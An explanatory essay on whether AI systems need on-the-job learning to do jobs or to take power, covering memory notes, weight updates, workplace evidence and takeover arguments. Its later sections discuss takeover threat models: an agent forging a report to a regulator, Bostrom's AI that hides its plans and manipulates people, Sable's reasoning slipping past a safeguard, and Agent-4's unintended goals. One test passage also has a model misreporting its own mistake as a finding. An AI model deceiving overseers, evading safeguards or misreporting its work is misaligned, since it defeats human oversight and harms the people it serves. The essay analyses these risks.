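# Learning on the Job and Whether AI Systems Need It to Gain Real-World Power

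## What it means for an AI system to learn on the job

Continual learning, informally called learning on the job, means lasting updates to an AI system during deployment that improve its later work without erasing its earlier abilities. Deployment is the period after training and release when the system is in use. Unlike people, most AI models do not learn this way. Their developers stop changing them at release, and whatever a model picks up in one session is lost unless a person or program records it.

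Between 2024 and 2026, many writers argued that AI could not do most jobs without learning on the job. Some also claim that AI could not take over without it, because gaining power depends on adapting to unfamiliar institutions from little feedback. Takeover here means that AI systems gain control of the world's main institutions and resources, and humans cannot reverse it.

Suppose a new employee joins the accounts department of a building firm. In her first week she learns that invoices above £5,000 need a second signature, and that one supplier bills under two names. No manual mentions either fact. By the second week she works faster, and by the third month colleagues bring her their odd cases. How much of this would happen if an AI system had her job?

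### From training to the end of a session

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Its weights are numbers that fix how strongly one unit acts on another, and together they determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers set these weights through training. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights whenever it makes mistakes, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of the post-training that follows is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. Developers might train it on a collection of radiological images, for instance, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones.

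Developers then build the model into a product. For office work, the product is usually an agent, a model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as opening files or sending messages. The harness is the software around the model that runs its actions and manages its tools and memory files.

A model's weights are usually frozen at release, meaning that they stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model learns nothing in this sense from its conversations with users. Developers do release new versions, which they may make by collecting feedback, fine-tuning on it and testing the result. (If an existing AI system trains the new model or helps to train it, the new one is a successor model.) An agent in the accounts office may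 therefore start one morning with different weights, but the difference will have come from the developer's training run and not directly from the agent's own week of invoices. There are exceptions, such as the model that edits itself in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), but freezing was still the normal arrangement in late 2026.

A frozen model can still adapt a great deal within a session by using its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If the office manager pastes in the rule about second signatures, the agent can apply it to the invoices that follow. This is called in-context learning. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the adaptation is lost when the session ends. Anthropic documents that each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context window. In a 2025 post reprinted by the newsletter Latent Space,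 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared such models to a coworker with anterograde amnesia, who cannot build up long-running knowledge or expertise.

The comparison can mislead people who have used a chatbot that remembers their name. Remembering the name doesn't change the chatbot's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, explains that the chatbot's software stores such details in a separate database and looks them up as needed, much as it would open an attachment.

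### What counts as learning well

To learn well on the job, an AI system must make updates that last, gain efficiently from each one, and avoid catastrophic forgetting. Even a single saved note is a lasting update, so an agent can meet the first requirement and still learn badly.

How long an update must last depends on the work. An agent that kept a whole three-month project in one context window would have learned for the purposes of that project, even if someone erased the session afterwards. Efficiency concerns how much experience a system needs in order to improve. The accounts clerk needs to be told about the second signature only once. A system that needed four hundred returned invoices to learn the same rule would be of little use in that office, even if it reliably remembered the rule afterwards.

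Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them. Researchers described it in small networks in 1989. It leaves a model worse than it was, whereas starting a new session only returns the model to its released condition. Accounts differ on how serious the problem remains. Transformer reports that it is no less inevitable in modern language models and may grow with size. The 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues nearly the opposite. Developers train today's models in several stages on very different material, and those stages could not work if each wiped out the one before. Studies also find that larger, pretrained networks forget less. The essay is more convincing than Transformer about training that developers plan themselves, but that evidence is weaker for a model whose weights changed after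 every working day, on whatever material came up that day.

Systems that learn by keeping text can forget what they learned when that text is condensed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which memory held in the context window lost 60% of its facts when software condensed older text to make room.

### The update formula

A benchmark of workplace tasks, the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), puts all these kinds of learning into one formula:

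(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ is the weights, s is the state the system keeps outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures, and e is the experience available for learning, including any feedback. The update rule U takes all three and returns new weights and a new outside state. The index n counts updates, and U has an index too because the learning rule may itself change.

Say that a supplier returns a payment with a complaint that it went to the wrong account. The complaint and the record of the payment are e. A system that could learn in every way open to it might adjust θ, so that it became a little better at spotting mismatched accounts in general, and also add the supplier's correct details to s. For a frozen model the formula shrinks to

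Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and only s moves. After a year of complaints the weights are still θ₀, those of the first morning. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, name this the frozen novice problem.

Xu and colleagues write the model's behaviour as P(X | θ, C), the probability of an output X given the weights θ and the contents C of the context window. The outside state s is not in that expression, so it affects the output only when the harness, or the agent by searching, copies the right part of it into C. The agent pays the right account when the supplier's note is in the context window, but if the search misses the note, the agent behaves as it would have on its first day.

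### Where the learning can sit

There are five main places in which an agent can hold what it has picked up.

| Place | An example from the accounts office | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A developer fine-tunes the model on the firm's old invoices, and it handles their layout without instructions | Until further training overwrites it |
| Context window | A colleague mentions at nine that a supplier has moved banks, and the agent uses the new details all morning | Until the session ends or the software drops the text |
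| External memory: notes, skill files or databases that an agent writes and later rereads | A note that invoices above £5,000 need a second signature | Until someone deletes or rewrites it |
| Harness | A new step in the software holds back every payment until the totals agree | Until someone changes the software |
| Tools | The agent writes a small program that matches invoices to orders, and keeps it for next time | As long as the program still works |

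In the formula, θ stands for the weights, and s includes saved notes, changes to the harness and new tools. Everything in s has its effect in the context window.

Claude Code uses several of these places at once. Users write instruction files, and the agent keeps notes from their corrections. Both load at the start of every conversation. Anthropic advises users to add an entry when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when a new teammate would need the same information. The company also warns that these files are context, not enforced rules. To block an action whatever the model decides, a user has to put the block into the harness. Similarly, an office that wants to guarantee second signatures needs a banking system that refuses to pay without them, because employees can overlook a memo.

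Notes also take up space in the context window. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per instruction file, because longer files use more of the window and the agent follows them less reliably. *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates roughly how long an agent could keep adding notes before it runs out of space. In its example, the context window holds one million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and each task needs half of it. If every task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the agent does ten tasks a day, the other half fills up in 500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 days. According to the essay, a newer model would probably arrive at about that point and compress the notes it inherits, which might make room for another 50 days of notes. An agent that searches a database instead of loading every note avoids this limit, but it then depends on finding the right note at the right moment.

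### Facts, skills and sample efficiency

Discussions of continual learning often run together three abilities that can come apart: keeping facts, gaining skills and learning from few examples.

Remembering facts is the easiest part of learning on the job for a model whose weights no longer change, because the facts can be stored outside it. A database can keep a supplier's account number indefinitely, and more accurately than a clerk would remember it.

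A skill is the ability to do something, including in cases that differ from those already seen. Part of a skill can be stored in a file. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), an agent must be able to call a stored skill, check its results and combine it with others into longer routines. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent fetches a relevant skill, carries it out with a frozen model, and uses the feedback to rewrite the skill for next time. Xu and colleagues object that this is closer to keeping a diary than to absorbing a lesson, since a diary helps only someone who consults it. They point to a 1981 study by Chi and others in which physics novices sorted problems by surface features, such as the presence of an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by the principle involved, such as conservation of energy. In their view, the experts had reorganised their knowledge,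 not merely added to it. They concede that a frozen model can work out or apply an abstract rule when the rule is in its input. The disagreement is therefore less about whether written skills work than about what the agent can do when the file is missing or does not fit the case.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or trial. It is separate from both storage and skill, so a system might retain everything and still need thousands of attempts to get better at anything. It matters most when feedback is sparse, meaning that information about success or failure arrives rarely, late or ambiguously. The clerk may hear in March that something she did in January annoyed a client, without being told what it was. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies something close to sample efficiency as the main weakness of current models. A mathematician who has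 learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, but language models do not reliably learn a new field as efficiently as their training on so many tasks would suggest. Changing a model's weights does not guarantee sample efficiency, since some ways of changing them need far more examples than others. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that training which adjusted both the weights and the text in the context window was up to three times more sample-efficient than training the weights alone.

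An experiment by Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system they tested, shows how hard it can be to tell the three apart. They gave frozen models 97 tasks at a simulated bank's service desk, each task four times, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each conversation, the agent wrote down a rule for later use. In one condition, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The success rate of the model Mistral Large rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without a memory in the first condition, and to 2.6 times in the second.

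The frozen agent clearly improved with little feedback. But the tasks were repeated, so an agent that had written down the right actions for a task could look them up the next time. The result with corrections is therefore good evidence that the agent can retain facts, but weaker evidence that it became skilled at banking. The gain from verdicts alone is stronger evidence of skill because nobody supplied the answers, although the agent could still reuse whatever had worked on the same task before.

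### The second week in the office

On the following Monday, an AI agent doing the clerk's job has whatever was saved to a file. That includes the signature threshold and the supplier's two names, if the agent noted them on the day. The program that matches invoices to orders still runs, last week's spreadsheets are in their folder, and a note on how the finance director likes her reports is at the top of the instructions. Advice on method, such as "check the purchase order before writing to the supplier", can also carry over, provided the agent drew the right lesson from what went wrong.

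The agent retains nothing from its work that nobody put into words. The human clerk has by now handled a few hundred invoices and has begun to notice when one looks odd, often before she can say why. The agent may have shown a similar ability late on Friday, when its context window held the whole day's work, but a page of notes preserves only the part it managed to describe, and its weights are the same as they were the previous Monday. If an unfamiliar kind of dispute comes in and no note applies, the agent has to rely on the abilities it had at release and whatever it can work out from the papers in front of it.

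An agent can pass on what it has learned more easily than she can. She has to explain her first week to a colleague, while an agent's files can go to another agent in seconds, even one that runs on a different model. Tablan and colleagues tried this with their bank. When Mistral Large read the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than when it worked unaided. Claude Sonnet 5 gained about 7 points from reading Mistral Large's memory.

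## The argument that AI cannot do most jobs without learning on them

An accounts clerk is of little use to her firm in her first week and quite useful by her third month, mostly because of what she has learned in that office. An AI agent that stays at its first-week level might take over parts of her job, but the argument is that it could not take over the whole job, and that the same is true of most office jobs.

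Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the comparison in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He likened OpenAI's model GPT-4 to a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. He thought developers could fix this, perhaps with context windows long enough to hold what a new colleague would read. A year later, Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), used the same gap to argue that progress would be slower than many expected. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.)

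### Patel's editing tools

Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast. By June 2025, he estimated, he had spent more than 100 hours building small tools to help produce it. He used language models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips to post online, and write essays with him passage by passage. The tasks were short and self-contained, and their input and output were text, so they should have suited language models well. He rated the results five out of ten.

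A new human editor might also have started at five. But his editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience and he liked, and changing how they worked. He could only keep rewriting the tools' instructions, and no version improved their work nearly as much. He concluded that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they can build up context, examine their own failures and get a little more efficient with practice.

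The models did learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he replaced a paragraph with his own version and told the model so, its next suggestions could be good. The model picked up his taste within a few paragraphs, but it lost all of that when the session ended.

Patel uses an analogy to argue that written notes can't make up for an AI system's inability to learn on the job. A teacher gives each of a series of students one attempt at playing the saxophone. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having played before. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, because learning it requires blowing, listening and adjusting.

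The analogy works for skills that are hard to put into words, but it makes the models look more like beginners than they are. A model that edits transcripts has already trained on an enormous amount of edited prose. It is more like an experienced saxophonist playing with an unfamiliar band, who may need only a page of notes about the arrangements. How well notes work depends on how much of the job is specific to one workplace.

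Patel also considered letting the software condense a long session into a summary and continue from it, as Claude Code does. He expected this to be brittle outside software engineering, where less of the work is text. Even in programming, Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He considered reinforcement learning too, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. He objected that his editors would never have become so good if he had needed to build a special training environment for every part of their work.

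Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on the podcast that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years. Patel wrote in the essay that he thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He pointed out that although Claude 4 Opus could already rewrite his transcripts, he still hired a person to do it because the person would learn what he wanted.

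The 25% estimate is a judgement based on one employer's experience with a handful of creative tasks, and no calculation supports it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests that Patel's work is unusually hard to automate and that most hours of white-collar work are much less bespoke. The estimate applies only if AI progress stops. Patel expected models to learn on the job eventually, and gave even odds that they would do it as well as people by 2032.

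### Training in one skill at a time

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also cited AI companies' spending as evidence. A supply chain of firms had grown up to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, which teach models to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that progress relied heavily on such training: OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for its flagship models over 18 months, and the gains came from what it did after pre-training.

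Patel found it odd to be enthusiastic about training all these skills into models beforehand and also expect AGI within a few years. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, he argued, this training is pointless, since people don't rehearse every program they might ever use before they take a job. But if models won't soon be able to learn this way, then AGI is not close.

Patel illustrated the point with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel didn't dispute that, but he said a developer would have to train a model for the way her laboratory prepared its slides, and then again for its next small task, and the cost would outweigh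 the benefit. Human workers are valuable, he argued, because nobody has to build separate training for each of their small tasks.

The macrophage example is more persuasive than the dilemma. Patel himself raises the objection that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having a model learn it again for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs also need many skills specific to one company. This is a good reason to think that training in advance won't be enough, but a weaker reason to think that AI companies expect their models to remain poor learners, because Excel is a common tool too. A company could believe that its models will learn well in three years and still want to sell an AI financial analyst next spring. Practice in many different environments may also make a model quicker to learn new tasks. Researchers could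 test this by checking whether models with more varied training pick up unfamiliar work faster after release.

Some people who expect rapid progress argue instead that the companies need only train an AI that can do AI research, and it will then work out how to make AI learn. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had struggled with for most of a century. This now looks too confident as a general view of research. The Chinese-language version of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, presents two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Finding a better learning method may still be harder for such a model than proving theorems, because experiments are slow and expensive and a proof is easier to check.

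### Notes, context and effort

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that Patel's hundred hours were nothing compared with the work that could go into such tools, though he agreed that spending more hours would not yet have been a good use of Patel's time. Many employees take years to become worth their cost, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Few companies had put that kind of effort into teaching an AI system one job, and it often made sense to wait while new models kept arriving.

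Mowshowitz also proposed fixes. If a few paragraphs of Patel's prose were enough to teach a model his style, Patel could load a collection of edited examples at the start of every session. If Claude Code kept undoing an improvement, a comment in the code could explain why it was there, as human programmers do. In the saxophone analogy, the notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, the teacher can send in the same student in the same state of mind as often as he likes, and the student can write a program that plays the instrument. Mowshowitz expected AI systems to get around the problem in these ways before they learned as people do. By February 2026 he predicted that skill files and context would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year.

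OpenAI's later work supports his point about lost explanations. OpenAI acknowledges that each time its software condensed a session, the summary could leave out details such as why an attempted fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes missed. The model's weights do not change.

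Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, changed his mind in February 2026 after using the coding agents then available. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects for similar problems. In one case, it noted that a step in preparing a dataset had caused trouble in an unrelated project two months earlier, and said it would keep this in mind. Ball wrote that a software engineer might learn the same thing over weeks in a job, and that he struggled to see why this should not count as learning on the job.

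This experience should count as learning on the job under any definition that includes saved files, but it is only one user's, in the field where Patel had expected written records to work best. A programmer's old projects are already on the computer, with the code and often the reasons for it, while there is no comparable record of why a podcast editor cut a joke.

### How much a worker learns from one correction

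Some critics think sample efficiency and generalization matter more than whether updates last. Generalization is the ability to apply a lesson to cases that differ from the original. A system that learned to cut one guest's digressions but left in the next guest's would make a poor editor, even if it never forgot a correction.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took a similar view in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted. He guessed that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models do worse at this because they learn less from each attempt and judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for a favourable judgement. He saw both weaknesses as differences of degree that were shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with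 some reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's transcripts, although nobody offered it as an easy-to-use product.

Patel and Greenblatt disagree less than this suggests. In December Patel asked for an AI that could learn from feedback in words, or from its own experience, and then generalise as a person does. An AI that kept lasting notes would not satisfy him unless it also learned efficiently from them. Greenblatt mainly disagrees with him about how often a lack of learning holds AI back. In mid-2025 he thought that something else was the limit for most useful tasks. In software engineering, for instance, models could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. Agents can now match a person given well over three hours, so that example is out of date, but it is still unclear what limits them in other jobs.

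### What firms reported in 2026

In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports that 37% credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Over the same period, the share of organisations expanding AI across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, and 80% of respondents in 2026 said that AI had made them personally more productive. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had (McKinsey, *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 2026).

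This is what one would expect if Patel is right. A tool that scores five out of ten helps someone who can correct it, but the employer still has to pay that person. However, the survey did not measure learning, and there are other explanations. About a fifth of respondents said that running costs limited their use of AI. The firms that gained most had redesigned their work around AI, but most firms had not. Accenture, another consultancy, similarly blames old computer systems and business processes that change too slowly, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*.

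In his December essay, Patel dismisses slow adoption as an excuse for missing capabilities. He borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, so an AI with human abilities should too. Patel argues that such an AI would be even easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a manager who wanted another good worker could start a second copy instead of risking a bad hire. He adds that office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that firms would pay trillions for AI that could replace them.

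This is a strong reply to the view that slow adoption alone explains why AI hasn't replaced more workers. A building firm doesn't redesign its accounts department to hire a clerk, so if it has to do so to use an AI agent, the agent probably lacks an ability that clerks have. But that ability might not be learning. Firms would be just as reluctant to replace people with an agent that was unreliable or had poor judgement, even if it remembered everything they told it.

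### Epoch AI's own jobs

The research group Epoch AI looked more directly at what current models lack by giving them its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

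*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgement. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newest models had also failed to meet the standard Epoch sets for employees.

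The models had only one attempt and received no corrections, so the test measures how good they are on the first day, but not whether they would have improved by the third month. Many new employees would also fail some of these tasks at first, and Epoch would keep them because they get better.

Two of the failures are relevant to learning. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style for graphics, and the model still produced a cluttered chart. Saving those examples would not have helped, because the model already had them and did not draw the right lesson. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models it was studying. A better memory would not have helped it learn from an error it did not recognize. Both cases fit Greenblatt's diagnosis better than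 the idea that models mainly need a way to store what they learn.

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This supports Patel's claim that raw intelligence is not what makes a good worker. But Mowshowitz had thought that earlier models no longer had this problem, and those models also had frozen weights, so a lack of learning on the job can't be the whole cause.

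Epoch already partly automates one step of a task, basic chart-making, in its daily work. Hong and colleagues dropped this step from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The model could already do this when Anthropic released it, so it did not need to learn it at Epoch.

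## Whether taking power requires learning on the job

Some people extend the argument about jobs, claiming that an AI could not take over without learning on the job. If an AI agent can't learn how one building firm's accounts department works, it seems even less likely to learn how to control a finance ministry.

People who hold this view seldom set it out step by step. As an argument, it has four premises:

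1. Power runs through particular institutions, such as one country's army, central bank or electricity grid.
2. How these institutions work is largely unwritten, and they change in response to an AI that tries to control them.
3. Feedback on such attempts is sparse.
4. What an AI knew at release is not enough to succeed, so an AI that cannot learn from this feedback stalls.

Suppose an agent is trying to gain control of a country's electricity regulator. The published rules leave decisions to a board of seven. In practice the board approves whatever the chief engineer recommends, and she relies on a retired colleague whom no document mentions. The agent sends her a forged technical report, and nothing happens for four months. She may have believed it, ignored it or passed it to the police. If she became suspicious, the regulator may now accept reports only in person, which would make what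 the agent learned about the old procedure useless.

The first three premises fit this case well, but not every way of gaining power. An AI trying to destroy institutions would need to know much less about them than one trying to run them. Feedback can also be frequent. An agent trying to break into a computer network finds out within seconds whether a password works.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, partly because "learn" can mean two things. If saving notes counts as learning, almost any long campaign for power requires learning, since the agent must at least remember what it has tried. But existing agents can save notes, so this version of the premise gives little reassurance. The premise is reassuring only if taking power requires learning that changes the model's weights, which is much harder to show.

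### Bostrom's six superpowers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential account of what an AI would need to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his list of six "superpowers". Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. The last column of this table, which is not Bostrom's, gives examples of what an AI might have to find out by trying.

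| Superpower | Its use in a takeover | What an AI might have to find out by trying |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Which changes to its design help |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | How opponents respond to its first moves |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control | Whom a particular official trusts |
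| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure | How one company has set up its network |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Which designs fail outside the laboratory |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | What customers in one market will pay for |

Learning from experience is not a separate item on the list. Intelligence amplification comes closest. Bostrom argues that a system with enough of this skill has every other intellectual ability within its "indirect reach", because it can develop whatever skills it lacks. The guide to an earlier chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, contrasts this with a system's direct reach, meaning the kinds of task it is already especially good at.

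On this view, an AI that could not learn on the job could give itself the ability. In Bostrom's takeover story, researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and develops any superpowers it lacked. After that, it secretly makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and then acts in the open. It would therefore be able to learn on the job before it needed to deal with a regulator.

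However, intelligence amplification improves how efficiently an AI learns without supplying the experience it needs to learn from. An AI that redesigned itself inside a data centre might then understand the regulator after five encounters instead of five hundred, but it still could not know about the retired colleague until it learned of him from a person or a document.

A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion agreed that intelligence amplification looked like the most important superpower, but thought others might be enough to get started. An AI that was superhuman at social manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it. An AI with a lot of money and ordinary social skills could probably do the same.

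Other critics question whether intelligence brings power so reliably. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans dominance over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A supercomputer might therefore be to people as an elephant is to mice, which it does not rule despite its much bigger brain.

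Bostrom attributes human success to slightly better mental faculties, which let people pass on knowledge more effectively. One participant asked why, in that case, general intelligence should matter rather than better ways to store and communicate information. Another pointed out that changes in intelligence can't account for the huge growth in human abilities over the past 20,000 years, which came from accumulated culture.

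This history supports the idea that power depends on accumulated learning, but it gives less support to the idea that the learning must change an AI's weights. People kept much of what they learned in writing, tools and other people's heads, and an AI agent's notes and programs resemble writing and tools.

One example from the discussion supports the second premise. A participant worried about an AI so good at trading shares that it gathered a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant, and that buyers would then have to sign on paper in person. An AI that had mastered electronic trading would need to learn something else quickly.

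### Byrnes and the chess engines

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who compared AI with skilled immigrants, thinks language models will always lack something important. In June 2026 he added a comparison with chess engines to his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. The 2026 version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, but no version will take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at the ones that would let AI transform the world.

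The comparison is a good reply to the claim that rapid progress is in itself evidence of danger, but it does not show that language models lack an ability that takeover requires. Stockfish can only play chess, whereas language models can write software, conduct research and talk to people, which covers a good part of Bostrom's list.

Byrnes does not present the comparison as proof. In the post, he explicitly leaves aside whether his view of language models is correct, partly because he does not want to publish ideas that could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. He has since said that he never published a full case and has no plans to. He would bet against language models taking over without becoming a proper superintelligence, but finds it hard to be sure.

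Byrnes gave some of his reasons in February 2026 to Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. He thought language models would be unable to "wipe out humans and run the world by themselves". People developed science and the economy by building new concepts on earlier ones, and he believes an AI could do this only if its weights kept changing to take in new knowledge. His more ordinary example was that someone who packs groceries often enough gets a feel for which things go together in a bag. This is also learning on the job, although nobody regards it as a great intellectual achievement.

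His other reason is that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and practice environments to train models before release, especially for coding, but no company is training them to take over the world. Byrnes hopes this will make them worse at it. That is reasonable, but the skills companies do train may overlap heavily with those needed to take power. A company that trains a model to negotiate contracts or find security flaws for paying customers is also training some of the skills on Bostrom's list.

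When Liron suggested that a takeover might not require learning on the job, Byrnes said he had no strong opinion. Later he said he did not know what taking over the world requires. He also limited his claim to language models acting "by themselves". He allowed that they might keep humans as slaves, in which case people could supply the knowledge the models lacked.

Even if Byrnes is right about language models, his view offers little long-term comfort. He expects researchers to develop a different kind of AI that learns continually as people do, and he put the chance of doom at about 90%, with caveats. Scott Alexander, a blogger, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that this could happen soon. He relies on a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that a wait that has already lasted T years will probably last about T more. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point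 in the wait, the chance of a breakthrough within the next t years is

1 − T / (T + t)

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nine years before Alexander wrote. The chance of an equally important advance within three years is therefore 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is about 25% within five years.

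The formula uses no information about AI research apart from two dates, so its percentages are weak evidence. Alexander's simpler argument is more persuasive. Companies already have enormous computing power, so if someone invented a better kind of learner, they could quickly try it at full scale. Even if taking power requires an ability that no current model has, an AI with that ability might be only a few years away.

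### Sable and Agent-4

Two well-known takeover stories include AI systems that keep learning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI called Sable, which the fictional company Galvanic runs on 200,000 specialised chips. Sable has a more human-like long-term memory than current models and can remember what it has learned. It performs better when it runs on more machines. The book compares this to 200,000 brains sharing their memories and what they learn.

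Learning matters to the plot before Sable leaves Galvanic's computers. During a 16-hour run, Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that it ends up reasoning in something like a new language. Galvanic had tested its safeguards on earlier models, but a safeguard that should have raised an alarm does not detect the danger in this new form of reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable its memory at the start, and they do not argue that it would have failed without it. They explain on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and they think it plausible that Sable would then have reached superintelligence easily.

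When the video makers AI in Context retold the story, they left out the long-term memory for simplicity and ran Sable as many separate copies. They wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. But their Sable fine-tunes its own weights, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it is not even a fictional example of a takeover with frozen weights.

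In *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Alexander helped write, the fictional company OpenBrain routinely updates its models' weights. It replaces its model Agent-1 with newer versions so often that "finishes training" is not an accurate description. By early 2027, OpenBrain trains its leading model almost continuously and updates the weights every day. Late that year, people have begun to speak of a later model, Agent-4, as a collective rather than as separate copies. Agent-4 can pursue ambitious goals over long periods, and its goals are not the ones its developers intended.

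In this story, AI systems become efficient learners late. Many thousands of copies of Agent-3 are already working on AI research before the gap between human and AI learning efficiency begins to close rapidly in September 2027. Alexander has explained that the earlier changes come from intelligence, speed and planning over longer periods, and that the resulting progress leads to efficient use of data.

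*AI 2027* therefore includes frequent updates, but does not treat human-like learning as necessary for AI to become powerful. In the story, AI systems first become excellent researchers and then work out how to learn better. Patel found this order of events very implausible.

### Gaining power with frozen weights

Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI on the forum LessWrong, believes that AGI built from language models and reinforcement learning would be in an excellent position to take over without any continual learning. He expects such systems could also build data centres using more than 400 terawatts of power by 2050, roughly 20 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy. He thinks a takeover could come well before then and might be mostly peaceful.

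Nesov separates two things that people call continual learning. Much of the discussion is about giving models longer memories, which he does not think would teach them deep skills. Updating all of a model's weights during use could teach such skills, and he thinks it would probably let AI redesign itself. He agrees that this stronger form would be extremely important, but he denies that AI needs it to take over.

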